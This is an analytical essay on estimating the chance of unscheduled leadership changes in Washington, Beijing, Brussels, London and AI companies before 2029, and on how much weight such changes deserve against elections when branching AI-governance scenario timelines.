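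Democrats may not even begin impeachment proceedings. Shephard (2026), in *The Democrats Think They Have a Choice on Impeachment. They Don’t*, found that party leaders had little interest in impeachment, though many of their voters wanted it. Two days after the election, Representative Jamie Raskin defended impeachment as a legitimate weapon against corrupt presidents, according to Walker (2026), in *Raskin Says Democrats Aren’t Afraid to Impeach Trump for a Third Time*. A House vote to impeach is quite possible in 2027, but a timeline should treat it as a news event, not as a change of leader.

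The two other routes are resignation and the 25th Amendment. Nixon resigned before the House had voted on impeachment, after senators of his own party told him he would lose. The 25th Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. If the president objects, two-thirds of both houses must agree, so removing an unwilling president this way is harder than impeachment, and nobody has ever done it.

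Conviction, resignation and the 25th Amendment together might add 2% to 5% by January 2029. This estimate is a judgement, and the only hard evidence for it is one resignation and no removals. Long-dated betting markets are a poor check on numbers this small.

### Censure in Brussels

The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission by a motion of censure, but it can't dismiss the president alone. The motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all members. In a Parliament of 720, that means at least 361 votes in favor, and 480 if every member votes for or against.

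The first censure motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed on 10 July 2025, by 360 votes to 175 with 18 abstentions, according to SIEPS's *The Centre Is Holding* (2026). Parliament rejected two more in October 2025 and another in January 2026, none with more than 179 votes in favour. When Parliament approved the Commission in November 2024, 282 members voted against it. Even if all 282 backed a censure motion, it would need at least 79 more votes to pass.

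The coalition behind von der Leyen is under strain. Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (25 November 2026) reported that the Socialists and the Liberals had suspended talks with her centre-right group after it again sided with the far right. But the two sides that dislike the Commission want opposite things from it, so they have trouble voting together.

The European Parliament has never passed a motion of censure against the Commission. The nearest case was in March 1999, when Jacques Santer's Commission resigned after a damning report on mismanagement, when it was likely to be censured. An earlier president, Franco Maria Malfatti, left in 1972 to run for the Italian parliament. Two early exits since 1958 is a rate of 2.9% a year, which implies about a 6% chance of another by January 2029. A Commission that resigns stays on as a caretaker until its replacement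 is ready, so the change of leader can come months after the resignation.

### Beijing without a named successor

China also has formal procedures for replacing a leader, but they are a poor guide to how one would actually fall. The party's Central Committee elects the general secretary and could in principle elect another. But party elders forced out Hu Yaobang in January 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in June 1989, and the formal bodies approved it. Deng Xiaoping held the most power at both times. The only paramount leader to lose power to rivals since 1949 was Hua Guofeng, whom Deng eased aside between 1978 and 1981. One case in 77 years is a rate of 1.3% a year. The 4.6% that Archigos implies for the middle group of countries seems too high for a party that has kept firm control of its army.

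The purges are hard to interpret. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities opened an investigation into the commission's other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. A leader who can do this is clearly powerful, and each purge removes people who might have organised against him.

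By Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's logic, though, a long-serving leader is safe partly because the remaining supporters expect to keep their places. Xi promoted or retained both men, so others may now doubt that loyalty protects them. Both effects are probably real, and a rate of 0.5% to 1.5% a year allows for either.

Xi has no named successor. This may make him safer, since discontented officials have nobody obvious to rally around. If he died, the constitution would make the vice president head of state, but it has no such rule for the post of party leader, which matters more. The Politburo would have to agree on a candidate, so a timeline should allow for weeks or months in which outsiders don't know who is in charge. A planned retirement at the 2027 congress would not count as an unscheduled change.

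### Parliamentary governments

Early exits are common in parliamentary systems because a prime minister needs the continued support of a majority. Between July 1945 and July 2024, Britain changed prime minister 19 times, including ten times between elections. The rate of changes between elections was about 12.7% a year, which gives a 25% chance of one over the period to January 2029. Four of the ten came between July 2016 and July 2024, so the recent rate is much higher.

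Leaders of coalition governments can also lose office when the coalition breaks up. The German government collapsed in November 2024, and the election came seven months early. The Dutch government fell in June 2025, after 11 months, when its largest party left. Such a collapse can matter to an AI timeline because the Netherlands has a role in chip export controls.

Rules can make a government's collapse less likely. The German parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a replacement at the same time, which it has done once, in 1982. An early election doesn't always change the leader. Theresa May called one in 2017, lost her majority and stayed in office for two more years.

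### Heads of AI companies

Some of the most important people in an AI timeline hold no public office. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated five days later. Only four directors had to vote for the dismissal, and outsiders had no warning of it.

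A guess based on large companies in general is that the head of a leading AI company has a 5% to 10% chance of leaving in a given year. That implies a 10% to 20% chance of leaving by January 2029, and a 42% to 67% chance that at least one of five such companies changes its head by then. A timeline in which all five keep the same leaders therefore rests on a fairly bold assumption.

The same arithmetic applies to governments. The ranges in the table imply a 17% to 36% chance that at least one of the leaders in the first three rows leaves unexpectedly. All the ranges are judgements based on the rates above.

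| Office | Main unscheduled routes | Chance by 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Natural death (7–13%), assassination (1–3%), resignation or removal (2–5%) | 9–20% |
| General secretary of the Chinese Communist Party | Death (4–8%), removal by rivals (1–3%) | 5–11% |
| President of the European Commission | Resignation, censure, death, departure for another post | 4–10% |
| British prime minister | Loss of party support, early election, resignation | 25–50% |
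| Head of one leading AI company | Dismissal by the board, resignation, death | 10–20% |

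## When an unscheduled change matters more than an election

By the estimates in the previous section, the chance of an early change of leader before January 2029 is about 9–20% in Washington and 5–11% in Beijing. Each major party has a much higher chance of winning the 2028 US election. An early change of leader therefore deserves more space in a timeline than the election only if it would have a larger effect on the governance outcome.

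### The break-even rule

Suppose an unscheduled event has probability *q*, and the chance of the governance outcome differs by *D* depending on whether the event happens. Its branch weight is *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², by the same formula as for an election. The event outweighs an election with probability *p* and difference *d* when

*q*(1 − *q*)*D*² > *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

For an even election, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, and the rule becomes *D* / *d* > 0.5 / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

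| Chance of the unscheduled event | Effect needed, as a multiple of the election's | Effect needed if the election makes a 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | Impossible (just over 100 points) |
| 2% | 3.6 | 71 points |
| 5% | 2.3 | 46 points |
| 10% | 1.7 | 33 points |
| 20% | 1.25 | 25 points |

An event can change a probability by at most 100 percentage points, so some events are too unlikely to matter more than a given election, however large their effect. An event with a 5% chance of happening can't matter more than a close election if the probability differs by 44 points or more depending on who wins.

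The rule gives rare events fairly high weight because it squares the effect. A forecaster might care instead about the average size of the change in the forecast, which is 2*q*(1 − *q*)*D*. On that measure, to matter as much as an even election, a 5% event needs 5.3 times the effect and a 10% event needs 2.8 times. Squaring makes sense for anyone who would suffer more from one large surprise than from several small ones.

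Timing can matter more than either formula. The result of the 2028 election can affect a decision due that summer only through what people do in anticipation of it. Almost any unscheduled change of leadership before the decision would matter more. If AI systems overtake the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, this will usually be the case.

A short period also leaves less time for a leader to die or lose power. A writer should therefore start from the date of the decision, list the elections and unscheduled departures that could come before it, and compare only those.

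### What happens to growth when a leader dies

*D* is the harder number to estimate. Leaders often lose power because their country is in trouble, so the changes that follow may have other causes. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided much of this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

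"Do Leaders Matter?", a paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers every national leader in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, assassins killed 28 and the other 77 died of illness or accident. Jones and Olken had enough growth data for 57 of those 77 deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

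When a leader died, the variance of changes in growth was 31% higher than normal. If leaders made no difference, it would have been about the same as at other times in the same country. Deaths made large changes in either direction more likely without raising or lowering growth on average, as would happen if some successors were better than their predecessors and others worse.

The 31% figure implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which is a very large effect. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone gives a five-year average a variance of 36 / 5, or 7.2. The leaders' variance is 31% of that, or about 2.2, and its square root is about 1.5. By the same figures, differences between leaders still account for only about a quarter of the variance in how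 growth changes after a leader dies, and chance accounts for the rest.

Jones and Olken found an effect of 2.1 points in autocracies and detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, they found strong effects in countries without political parties and none in countries with them. Effects were also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature.

China's powerful party would put it among the autocracies where a change of leader had no detectable effect on growth, yet it is one of the most dramatic cases in the data. Growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death in 1976. A party can restrain a leader but apparently doesn't always, and a writer who relied only on the average for one-party states would have missed the largest change in modern Chinese policy.

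Economic growth is a demanding test of whether leaders matter, because a leader can change a policy without changing the whole economy. When Jones and Olken looked at policies, they found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, but no convincing changes in public spending, trade or armed conflict. Wars are rare, so they could easily have missed an effect on conflict.

### Assassins who missed

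In a second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same economists identified 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. They compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, because once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader survives is largely luck. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, since assassins are more likely to strike in troubled countries.

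A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, puts this at three times the background rate. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. The evidence for an effect on conflict was weaker and depended on the size of the war.

With a 13-point effect, an event that has a 10% chance of happening would matter about as much as a close election with an 8-point effect. But the average combines many small changes with a few very large ones, and nobody knows in advance whether a particular death will cause a small change or a very large one.

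### Two challenges to the growth result

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify which leaders had affected economic growth. They approached this like judging teachers by their pupils' test scores, where a few good results may be luck. Their method shrinks a leader's growth record towards the average, typically by a factor of six. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among them, because growth in autocracies is so erratic.

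The finding that autocrats matter more may also depend on the data. In an earlier draft, *Shrinking dictators* (2017), Easterly and Pennings found that leaders varied more in autocracies when they used one edition of the standard growth statistics, but about equally in both systems when they used another. They also cite Johnson and colleagues, who repeated the 2005 study with revised statistics and found that democratic leaders affected growth and autocratic ones did not, the opposite of the original result. The original sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so a few revised figures could change the result.

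*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) raises a different problem. A sudden death disrupts a government, and that alone could change growth even if every leader were equally good. Jones and Olken had partly allowed for this by also leaving out the first year or two after each death, and the effect remained.

Berry and Fowler then used a different test, covering all changes of leader from 1876 to 2010. They measured how well the identity of the leader explained growth in each country, then shuffled the order of the leaders a thousand times, keeping the length of each one's time in office, and measured it again. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They again estimated the effect at about 1.5 points a year for all leaders and about 2 points for autocrats. The evidence was strong in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy,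 weaker in lasting autocracies and almost absent in lasting democracies.

Two quite different methods show that leaders matter, and by roughly the same amount. The contrast between autocracies and democracies is plausible but less certain. Neither method predicts the direction of a given successor's effect, and Easterly and Pennings give good reason to think that even decades of growth data rarely establish it for a single leader.

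Berry and Fowler also found that American governors had no detectable effect on incomes or employment in their states, but that differences between governors explained about 18% of the variation in federal aid and in property crime. These results hardly changed when they removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a democracy, a new leader of the same party can therefore still change policy. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' results, but measures such as return on assets would not show whether an AI company releases a dangerous model.

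### Why most regimes outlive their leaders

Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied a broader outcome, whether the regime itself survived. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, their article in Good Authority, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The same group still held power a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other changes of leader, such as coups and revolts, only 43% of regimes lasted a year.

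Comparing leaders' natural deaths with coups and revolts exaggerates the calming effect of a natural death, because coups and revolts tend to happen to regimes that are already failing. But the explanation for the effect is convincing. When a leader dies in office, the people who chose to support the regime would lose their privileges if it fell, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly.

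The regime collapsed after 22% of leaders' deaths in highly personal dictatorships, compared with 6% where a party, the army or a royal family could organise the succession.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, expect foreign policy to follow the same pattern. If a leader dies or insiders force them out, the successor usually comes from the same elite and shares its broad aims, so policy changes only slightly. Protests bring down more of the elite and allow larger changes. This fits the evidence from United Nations votes that policy shifts most when a new leader depends on different supporters. "The leader is gone" is therefore too vague for a branch point in a timeline, because the effect depends on how the leader left.

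### Truman, Stalin, Trudeau and Yoon

Averages leave out the detail a scenario needs. In each of these four cases, a leader left unexpectedly while a major decision was pending.

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Harry Truman, who had been vice president for 82 days, knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, mentioned a powerful new explosive to him that evening and gave him a full briefing on 25 April. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, less than four months after Truman took office.

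The change of president from Roosevelt to Truman may not have changed the decision to use the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's part as a choice not to interfere with existing plans. Roosevelt might have offered Japan different terms, but he had approved the plans and discussed using the bomb against Japan with Winston Churchill. A new leader who inherits a secret programme late has little time to learn about it, and the easiest course is to let it continue.

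Roosevelt's death probably had a clearer effect on an agreement with Britain. In September 1944 he and Churchill had initialled a secret note promising full atomic cooperation after the war. Few American officials knew of it, and after Roosevelt died the US government couldn't find its copy. Most members of Congress had never heard of the promise when they passed a law in 1946 that ended the cooperation.

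Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, during the Korean War. Truce talks had broken down the previous October over prisoners who did not want to go home. Two weeks after he died, the new Soviet leaders decided to seek an end to the war. On 30 March China proposed sending those prisoners to a neutral country, and the two sides signed an armistice on 27 July.

Historians still dispute how much Stalin's death contributed to the Korean armistice. The sequence of events suggests that he had been the obstacle, and he had urged the Chinese to hold out in 1952. But China and North Korea were exhausted, and Dwight Eisenhower had become US president on 20 January 1953 after promising to end the war. In February, before Stalin died, an American general had proposed an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners. Stalin died 44 days after Eisenhower took office, so nobody can confidently separate the effects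 of the unscheduled transition in Moscow from those of the scheduled one in Washington.

In Canada, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader. Parliament was prorogued the same day, and every bill it had not passed died. One of these bills contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, came from the same party, but his AI minister said in June 2025 that the government would put less emphasis on regulation.

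Trudeau's resignation killed the bill, which was already unlikely to pass. A dispute over documents had blocked most business in the House of Commons since the autumn, the opposition parties were ready to bring down the government, and the law required an election by October 2025. The bill probably died only a few months sooner than it would have otherwise. The larger effect of the resignation may have been to give a new leader the chance not to revive the bill.

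South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. Twelve days later the assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's first general law on AI, and 260 of the 264 members present voted for it.

This upheaval changed AI law very little because both main parties supported the bill. A committee had approved it in November, before the crisis. The acting president still had some power to obstruct legislation, and had vetoed six other bills a week before the vote. The assembly then impeached him too, and another acting president promulgated the AI law in January 2025. It took effect a year later, under a newly elected president from the other main party.

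### A Chinese succession outside the schedule

Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette's *After Xi* (2021) describes four ways Xi Jinping's rule could end: a handover at the 2022 party congress, a planned retirement in 2027 or 2032, a challenge or coup by rivals, and sudden death or incapacity. Xi took a third term in 2022, which ruled out the handover. In October 2026, Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* reported that he was preparing for a fourth, with no heir and a leadership thinned by his purges.

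The field of possible successors to Xi Jinping narrowed further on 24 November 2026, when the state news agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. Yang (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum* that some observers had considered Chen a promising successor. IANS (2026) reports in *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* that the news surprised people who were used to Chinese purges.

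According to Yang, dictators can't safely ignore the succession, but they can't safely tolerate an obvious successor either. Kazakhstan shows the danger of choosing one. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed over the presidency in 2019 but kept control of the security council. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount that in January 2022 his chosen successor used a wave of protests to force him out of that post and arrest his allies.

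Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* likewise predicts that Xi will avoid naming an heir far in advance and will probably rule until he dies. It describes an orderly succession as unlikely because rival networks would compete and the party's rules are easy to manipulate. Browne (2026) argues in *Xi's 'death watch' will become a global spectacle* that China's internal risks have become risks for the whole world.

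China's policies may be more stable than its succession. A contributor to The Asan Forum argues that the country's current direction began before Xi took power, and that its future depends on whether his successors share the assumptions behind it. The government's drive for home-grown technology, for example, dates from a plan published in 2006, six years before Xi became party leader. Almost any successor would want China to have advanced AI and its own chips.

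A successor's ability to make commitments is less certain. The deal in *AI 2040* requires China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, which a new leader who still needed the army's support might find impossible to accept. But the new leadership might also want calm abroad while it settled its own disputes, as Stalin's successors seem to have done. It is therefore unclear whether a change of leader would make such a deal more or less likely.

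China's history suggests that having an agreed successor matters a great deal. When Deng Xiaoping died in February 1997, Jiang Zemin had led the party for more than seven years, and policy barely changed. When Mao died in September 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had little support of his own. Hua had Mao's widow and her closest allies arrested within a month, but the largest change, the turn towards markets, came only after Deng overtook him in late 1978, more than two years after Mao's death. A timeline in which the main AI decisions fall within a year of Xi's death should probably feature confusion more than a new direction.

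In a hypothetical example, the governance outcome is whether the US and China have a verified agreement on AI by the end of 2030.

| Situation in January 2029 | Probability | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xi has stayed in office | 92% | 40% |
| Xi has left, and the party quickly agreed on a successor | 6% | 35% |
| Xi has left, and rivals are fighting over the leadership | 2% | 10% |

The branch weight is about 0.0019, the same as for a close US election with a 9-point effect. About nine-tenths of it comes from the table's last row. Merging the two kinds of exit halves the branch weight, so a contested succession is a better branch point than Xi's departure. The table assumes that a quarter of departures lead to a contest, slightly more than the 22% of personal dictatorships that collapse after a leader's death, because a party can survive a leadership fight.

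### The death of a US president

If Donald Trump died in office, JD Vance would become president at once, with the same party and officials in place, which suggests continuity. In China, by contrast, the main uncertainty would be who takes over.

A new president from the same party could still change AI policy quickly, since presidents can change executive orders and export controls on their own. Truman inherited Roosevelt's cabinet, but by the end of September 1945 he had replaced seven of its ten department heads. The fight over the AI executive order of June 2026 was between factions within one administration, and a new president could favour the side that lost.

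Replacing Vance as vice president would be harder. A new vice president needs the approval of both houses of Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. Until Congress approved one, the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, would be next in line, so a second death would put Democrats in the White House. A Democratic Congress took about two months to confirm Gerald Ford in 1973 and four to confirm Nelson Rockefeller in 1974.

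A president's death could also affect the next election. All four vice presidents who succeeded a president who died in the twentieth century won the following election, while Ford, who took over after Nixon's resignation, lost. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern. Even if becoming president raised Vance's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the winner's party made a 15-point difference to the chance of licences, the overall chance of licences would change by only 3 points.

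The direct effect of an early succession on the chance of a licensing law by the end of 2030 is probably no more than 5 to 10 points, because Congress has to pass the law and voters will choose again in 2028. At a 15% chance of an early exit, the break-even multiple is 1.4, so the exit would need an effect of at least 14 to 28 points to match an election with an effect of 10 to 20 points. The election is therefore usually the better branch point. The early exit is the better one for a choice the president makes alone before January 2029, such as whether to stop a model's release.

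### Conditions that raise the effect

Five conditions make a large effect more likely. The table applies them to the two governments that matter most in AI scenarios.

| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Few constraints on the leader | Partly: weak for orders and export controls, strong for laws | Yes, although officials can delay or dilute instructions |
| No agreed successor | No, except for the vice presidency | Yes |
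| Secret programmes | Partly: the framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in October 2026 | Probably, but outsiders can't tell |
| Agreements resting on personal trust | Likely in any early deal with China | Likely in any early deal with the US |
| A decision due within months | Depends on the timeline | Depends on the timeline |

Secrecy can make a leader's plans more or less likely to survive a transition. It favoured continuity in the use of the atomic bomb because it left Truman little time to question the plans, but it undid the promise to Britain because almost nobody knew the promise existed. A writer who includes a secret AI project should decide who besides the president knows about it.

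Personal agreements are already part of AI diplomacy. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement appears in official accounts of their meeting, but no treaty binds either country to it. Biden left office two months later, so if Xi left too, neither leader who made the agreement would be in power.

These conditions have the greatest effect when they occur together. Suppose the two governments are close to a deal in the spring of 2029, Xi has no heir, and the deal depends on his personal authority. There is about a 2% chance that he leaves during six months of talks. If his departure cut the chance of a deal by 40 percentage points, it would still carry as much branch weight as a close election with an 11-point effect. If the terms were public and several senior Chinese leaders had endorsed them, his departure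 might cut the chance by 10 points, which would give it the same weight as a close election with an effect of less than 3 points.

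## How many branches to draw and when to revise them

A timeline to 2032 could branch on the date AI R&D is automated, the 2028 presidential election, control of Congress, the president leaving office early, or a sudden change of leader in China. If each of these five has two possible outcomes, there are 2⁵, or 32, paths. At 1,500 words per path, the scenario would be 48,000 words long, and a sixth event would double that.

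CFG faced a larger version of this problem when it built its scenarios. It treated each of its nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were implausible together. For example, it thought an AI arms race between the US and China was unrealistic unless AI had already automated much of AI research. Ruling out one such pair removes a quarter of the combinations. CFG grouped what remained into about ten stories, and kept a variation separate only if it would change what a decision-maker should do.

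Less convincingly, CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. Omissions like this help readers look for dangers, but they tilt the set towards bad outcomes, so readers can't judge how likely those outcomes are from the number of bad stories.

### Cutting down the paths

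A writer with probabilities can prune more systematically:

1. Choose one governance outcome and calculate the branch weight of each event.
2. Fork on the event with the largest branch weight, then recalculate the others within each branch. An election may matter in one branch and hardly at all in another.
3. Merge paths on which the outcome is about equally likely, unless readers would need to prepare for them differently.
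4. Treat unscheduled changes of leader as an overlay, a short separate account of what would happen if a leader left, which readers can apply to any branch at any date.

Using the overlay for unscheduled leadership changes saves the most work, because adding a branch for a possible change in each quarter from 2027 to 2032 would add 24 branches to every path.

### A tree from December 2026 to the end of 2032

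Suppose the governance outcome is whether the US and China have a verified agreement limiting AI development in force at the end of 2032. The tree asks three questions:

- Does AI R&D automation arrive before the inauguration of 20 January 2029? The three median forecasts used earlier gave chances of 80%, 51% and 22%, which average 51%. The tree uses 50%.
- Which party wins in 2028? The tree gives the Democrats 60%, the middle of the range suggested earlier.
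- Does China's leader change outside the schedule by the end of 2032? The earlier range of 5–11% by January 2029 has a midpoint of 8%, or about 3.8% a year. Over six years that comes to 21%, and the tree uses 20%.

For simplicity, the tree treats the three answers as independent. The chances of an agreement are invented, based on the assumptions that early automation leaves little time to prepare inspections and that the current president will already have made the main decisions. The winner in 2028 therefore makes only a small difference to these chances.

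| Automation | Winner in 2028 | China's leader | Probability of the path | Chance of an agreement | Path and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Democrat | No unscheduled change | 24% | 16% | 3.84% |
| Early | Democrat | Unscheduled change | 6% | 12% | 0.72% |
| Early | Republican | No unscheduled change | 16% | 14% | 2.24% |
| Early | Republican | Unscheduled change | 4% | 10% | 0.40% |
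| Late | Democrat | No unscheduled change | 24% | 40% | 9.60% |
| Late | Democrat | Unscheduled change | 6% | 30% | 1.80% |
| Late | Republican | No unscheduled change | 16% | 30% | 4.80% |
| Late | Republican | Unscheduled change | 4% | 20% | 0.80% |

The path probabilities add up to 100%, and the last column adds up to 24.2%, the overall chance of an agreement.

On these figures, the date of automation removes 5.2% of the uncertainty about an agreement, the election 0.5% and a change in Beijing 0.4%. The first fork should therefore be the date of automation. If it comes early, the four paths give similar chances of an agreement, from 10% to 16%, and the writer can merge them. If it comes late, the election makes a 10-point difference, which justifies a second fork. That leaves three branches:

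| Branch | Probability | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Early automation | 50% | 14% |
| Late automation, Democratic president | 30% | 38% |
| Late automation, Republican president | 20% | 28% |

Knowing all three answers would remove 6.4% of the uncertainty, and the three branches keep 92% of that reduction. The change in Beijing becomes an overlay and cuts the chance of an agreement by a quarter to a third in whichever branch it occurs. The 2028 election still takes place in the early branch, but the timeline doesn't split there.

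If the governance outcome were a US licensing law by the end of 2030, a change of leader in Beijing would hardly matter, and the election should probably rank higher.

### Changing one input

The overall chance of an agreement depends much more on the date of automation than on the other two probabilities:

| Input | Old value | New value | Overall chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation before January 2029 | 50% | 80% | 18.3% |
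| Automation before January 2029 | 50% | 22% | 29.7% |
| Democratic victory | 60% | 70% | 24.8% |
| Unscheduled change in China | 20% | 30% | 23.5% |

The date of automation also affects how much the election matters. The election removes 0.8% of the uncertainty when the chance of early automation is 22%, but only 0.2% when the chance is 80%. In the second case, a writer could leave out the second fork.

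The election's importance depends even more on the assumed difference between the parties. If late automation under a Democrat made an agreement 30 percentage points more likely than under a Republican, instead of 10, knowing the election result would remove 2.9% of the uncertainty, about six times as much as before. A writer could improve this tree by refining the estimates of when automation will arrive and what each party would do if it arrived late.

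### Why vivid branches seem too likely

The path probabilities add up to 100% because they come from multiplying the answers to separate questions. People who imagine each path and then judge its likelihood tend to get a much higher total.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in experiments described in his *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006), Tetlock asked political experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

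The experts most prone to this error were specialists whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. In the rest of the book, foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain events through one big theory. Hedgehogs did better here because they dismissed the strange scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. A well-informed, open-minded writer of AI timelines is probably more at risk of this error than a dogmatic one.

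The usual explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge a description of an event, and different descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. If *s*(A) is how much support someone finds for A, and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose a Chinese succession could go in four equally convincing ways, each with a support of 1. Each should have a 25% chance, because its support is 1 out of a total of 4. But someone judging one of them may lump the other three together as "something else", which brings fewer details to mind and might get a support of only 2 instead of 3. The one being judged then seems to have a chance of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. Judging all four this way gives a total of 133%.

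With only two possibilities, people judge each against the other, so both judgements use the same two amounts of support and add up to 100%. *Support Theory* also reports that the error is smaller when people judge frequencies, so a writer might ask how many of 100 similar futures would follow a path instead of asking for its probability.

### Making the probabilities add up

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found the same error in 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts judged how likely a fictional detainee was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues. The researchers could calculate the correct answers from the same information.

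Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence method that checks every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, against 154% for analysts who worked in their own way, though the difference was not statistically significant. When asked only whether the man was friendly or hostile, both groups gave probabilities that added up to close to 100% (95% and 98%).

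The researchers then replaced each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each number drops by 5 points to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

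When Mandel and colleagues applied the correction to random numbers, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts' estimates. The correction removes one known mistake but doesn't help a writer judge which path is most likely.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports other experiments in which this kind of correction always improved accuracy. Giving more weight to people whose original numbers were more consistent is less reliable, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that it sometimes made the combined forecast worse. A small team of writers should therefore correct everyone's numbers and take a simple average.

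A writer can quickly correct the probabilities by dividing each one by their total. In Tetlock's Canadian exercise, an expert whose probabilities added up to 158% would lower a 30% estimate to 19%.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found in five studies that people who know their numbers must add up to 100% make a different mistake, drifting towards giving every listed possibility an equal share. Knowing the subject reduces this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis show it. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the finding but concluded that the bias depends more on context than expected.

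A writer drawn towards equal shares would lean towards 12.5% per path with eight paths and 33% with three, so merging paths could change the probabilities even though nothing in the world had changed. Estimating each yes-or-no question separately and multiplying the results, as in the tree above, is safer. But each estimate is then pulled towards 50%, which is a serious error for a rare event such as a leader's death, so the writer should compare the estimate for such an event with a hazard rate.

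Training also helps a little. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different 45-minute lessons. One lesson taught them to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Another taught them to start from similar past cases and average several estimates. Both groups forecast better than people with no training, but the second group did best. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result is weak evidence about a six-year tree.

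### Letting software find the branches

Software can search more combinations than a workshop has time for. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates chains of events from a list of actors, their aims and the actions open to them. The program rejects chains that contradict themselves or in which actors do things for no reason. It then keeps one chain for each distinct result, on the same principle as merging paths that lead to the same governance outcome. Unlike an earlier IBM tool, which scored its chains by likelihood, Polyscene doesn't rank them.

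The researchers tried the program on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program found eight reachable combinations. Counting brief exchanges of strikes as wars, three pairs went to war in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Each of these wars appeared in at least one of the eight combinations, as did two wars that did not happen.

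This result is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers already knew about the wars when they reported the test. The program was also better at finding the wars than at explaining how they would start, which matters because a timeline writer needs the order of events to be right too. In its path to the war in Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia. In its simplest path to a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did.

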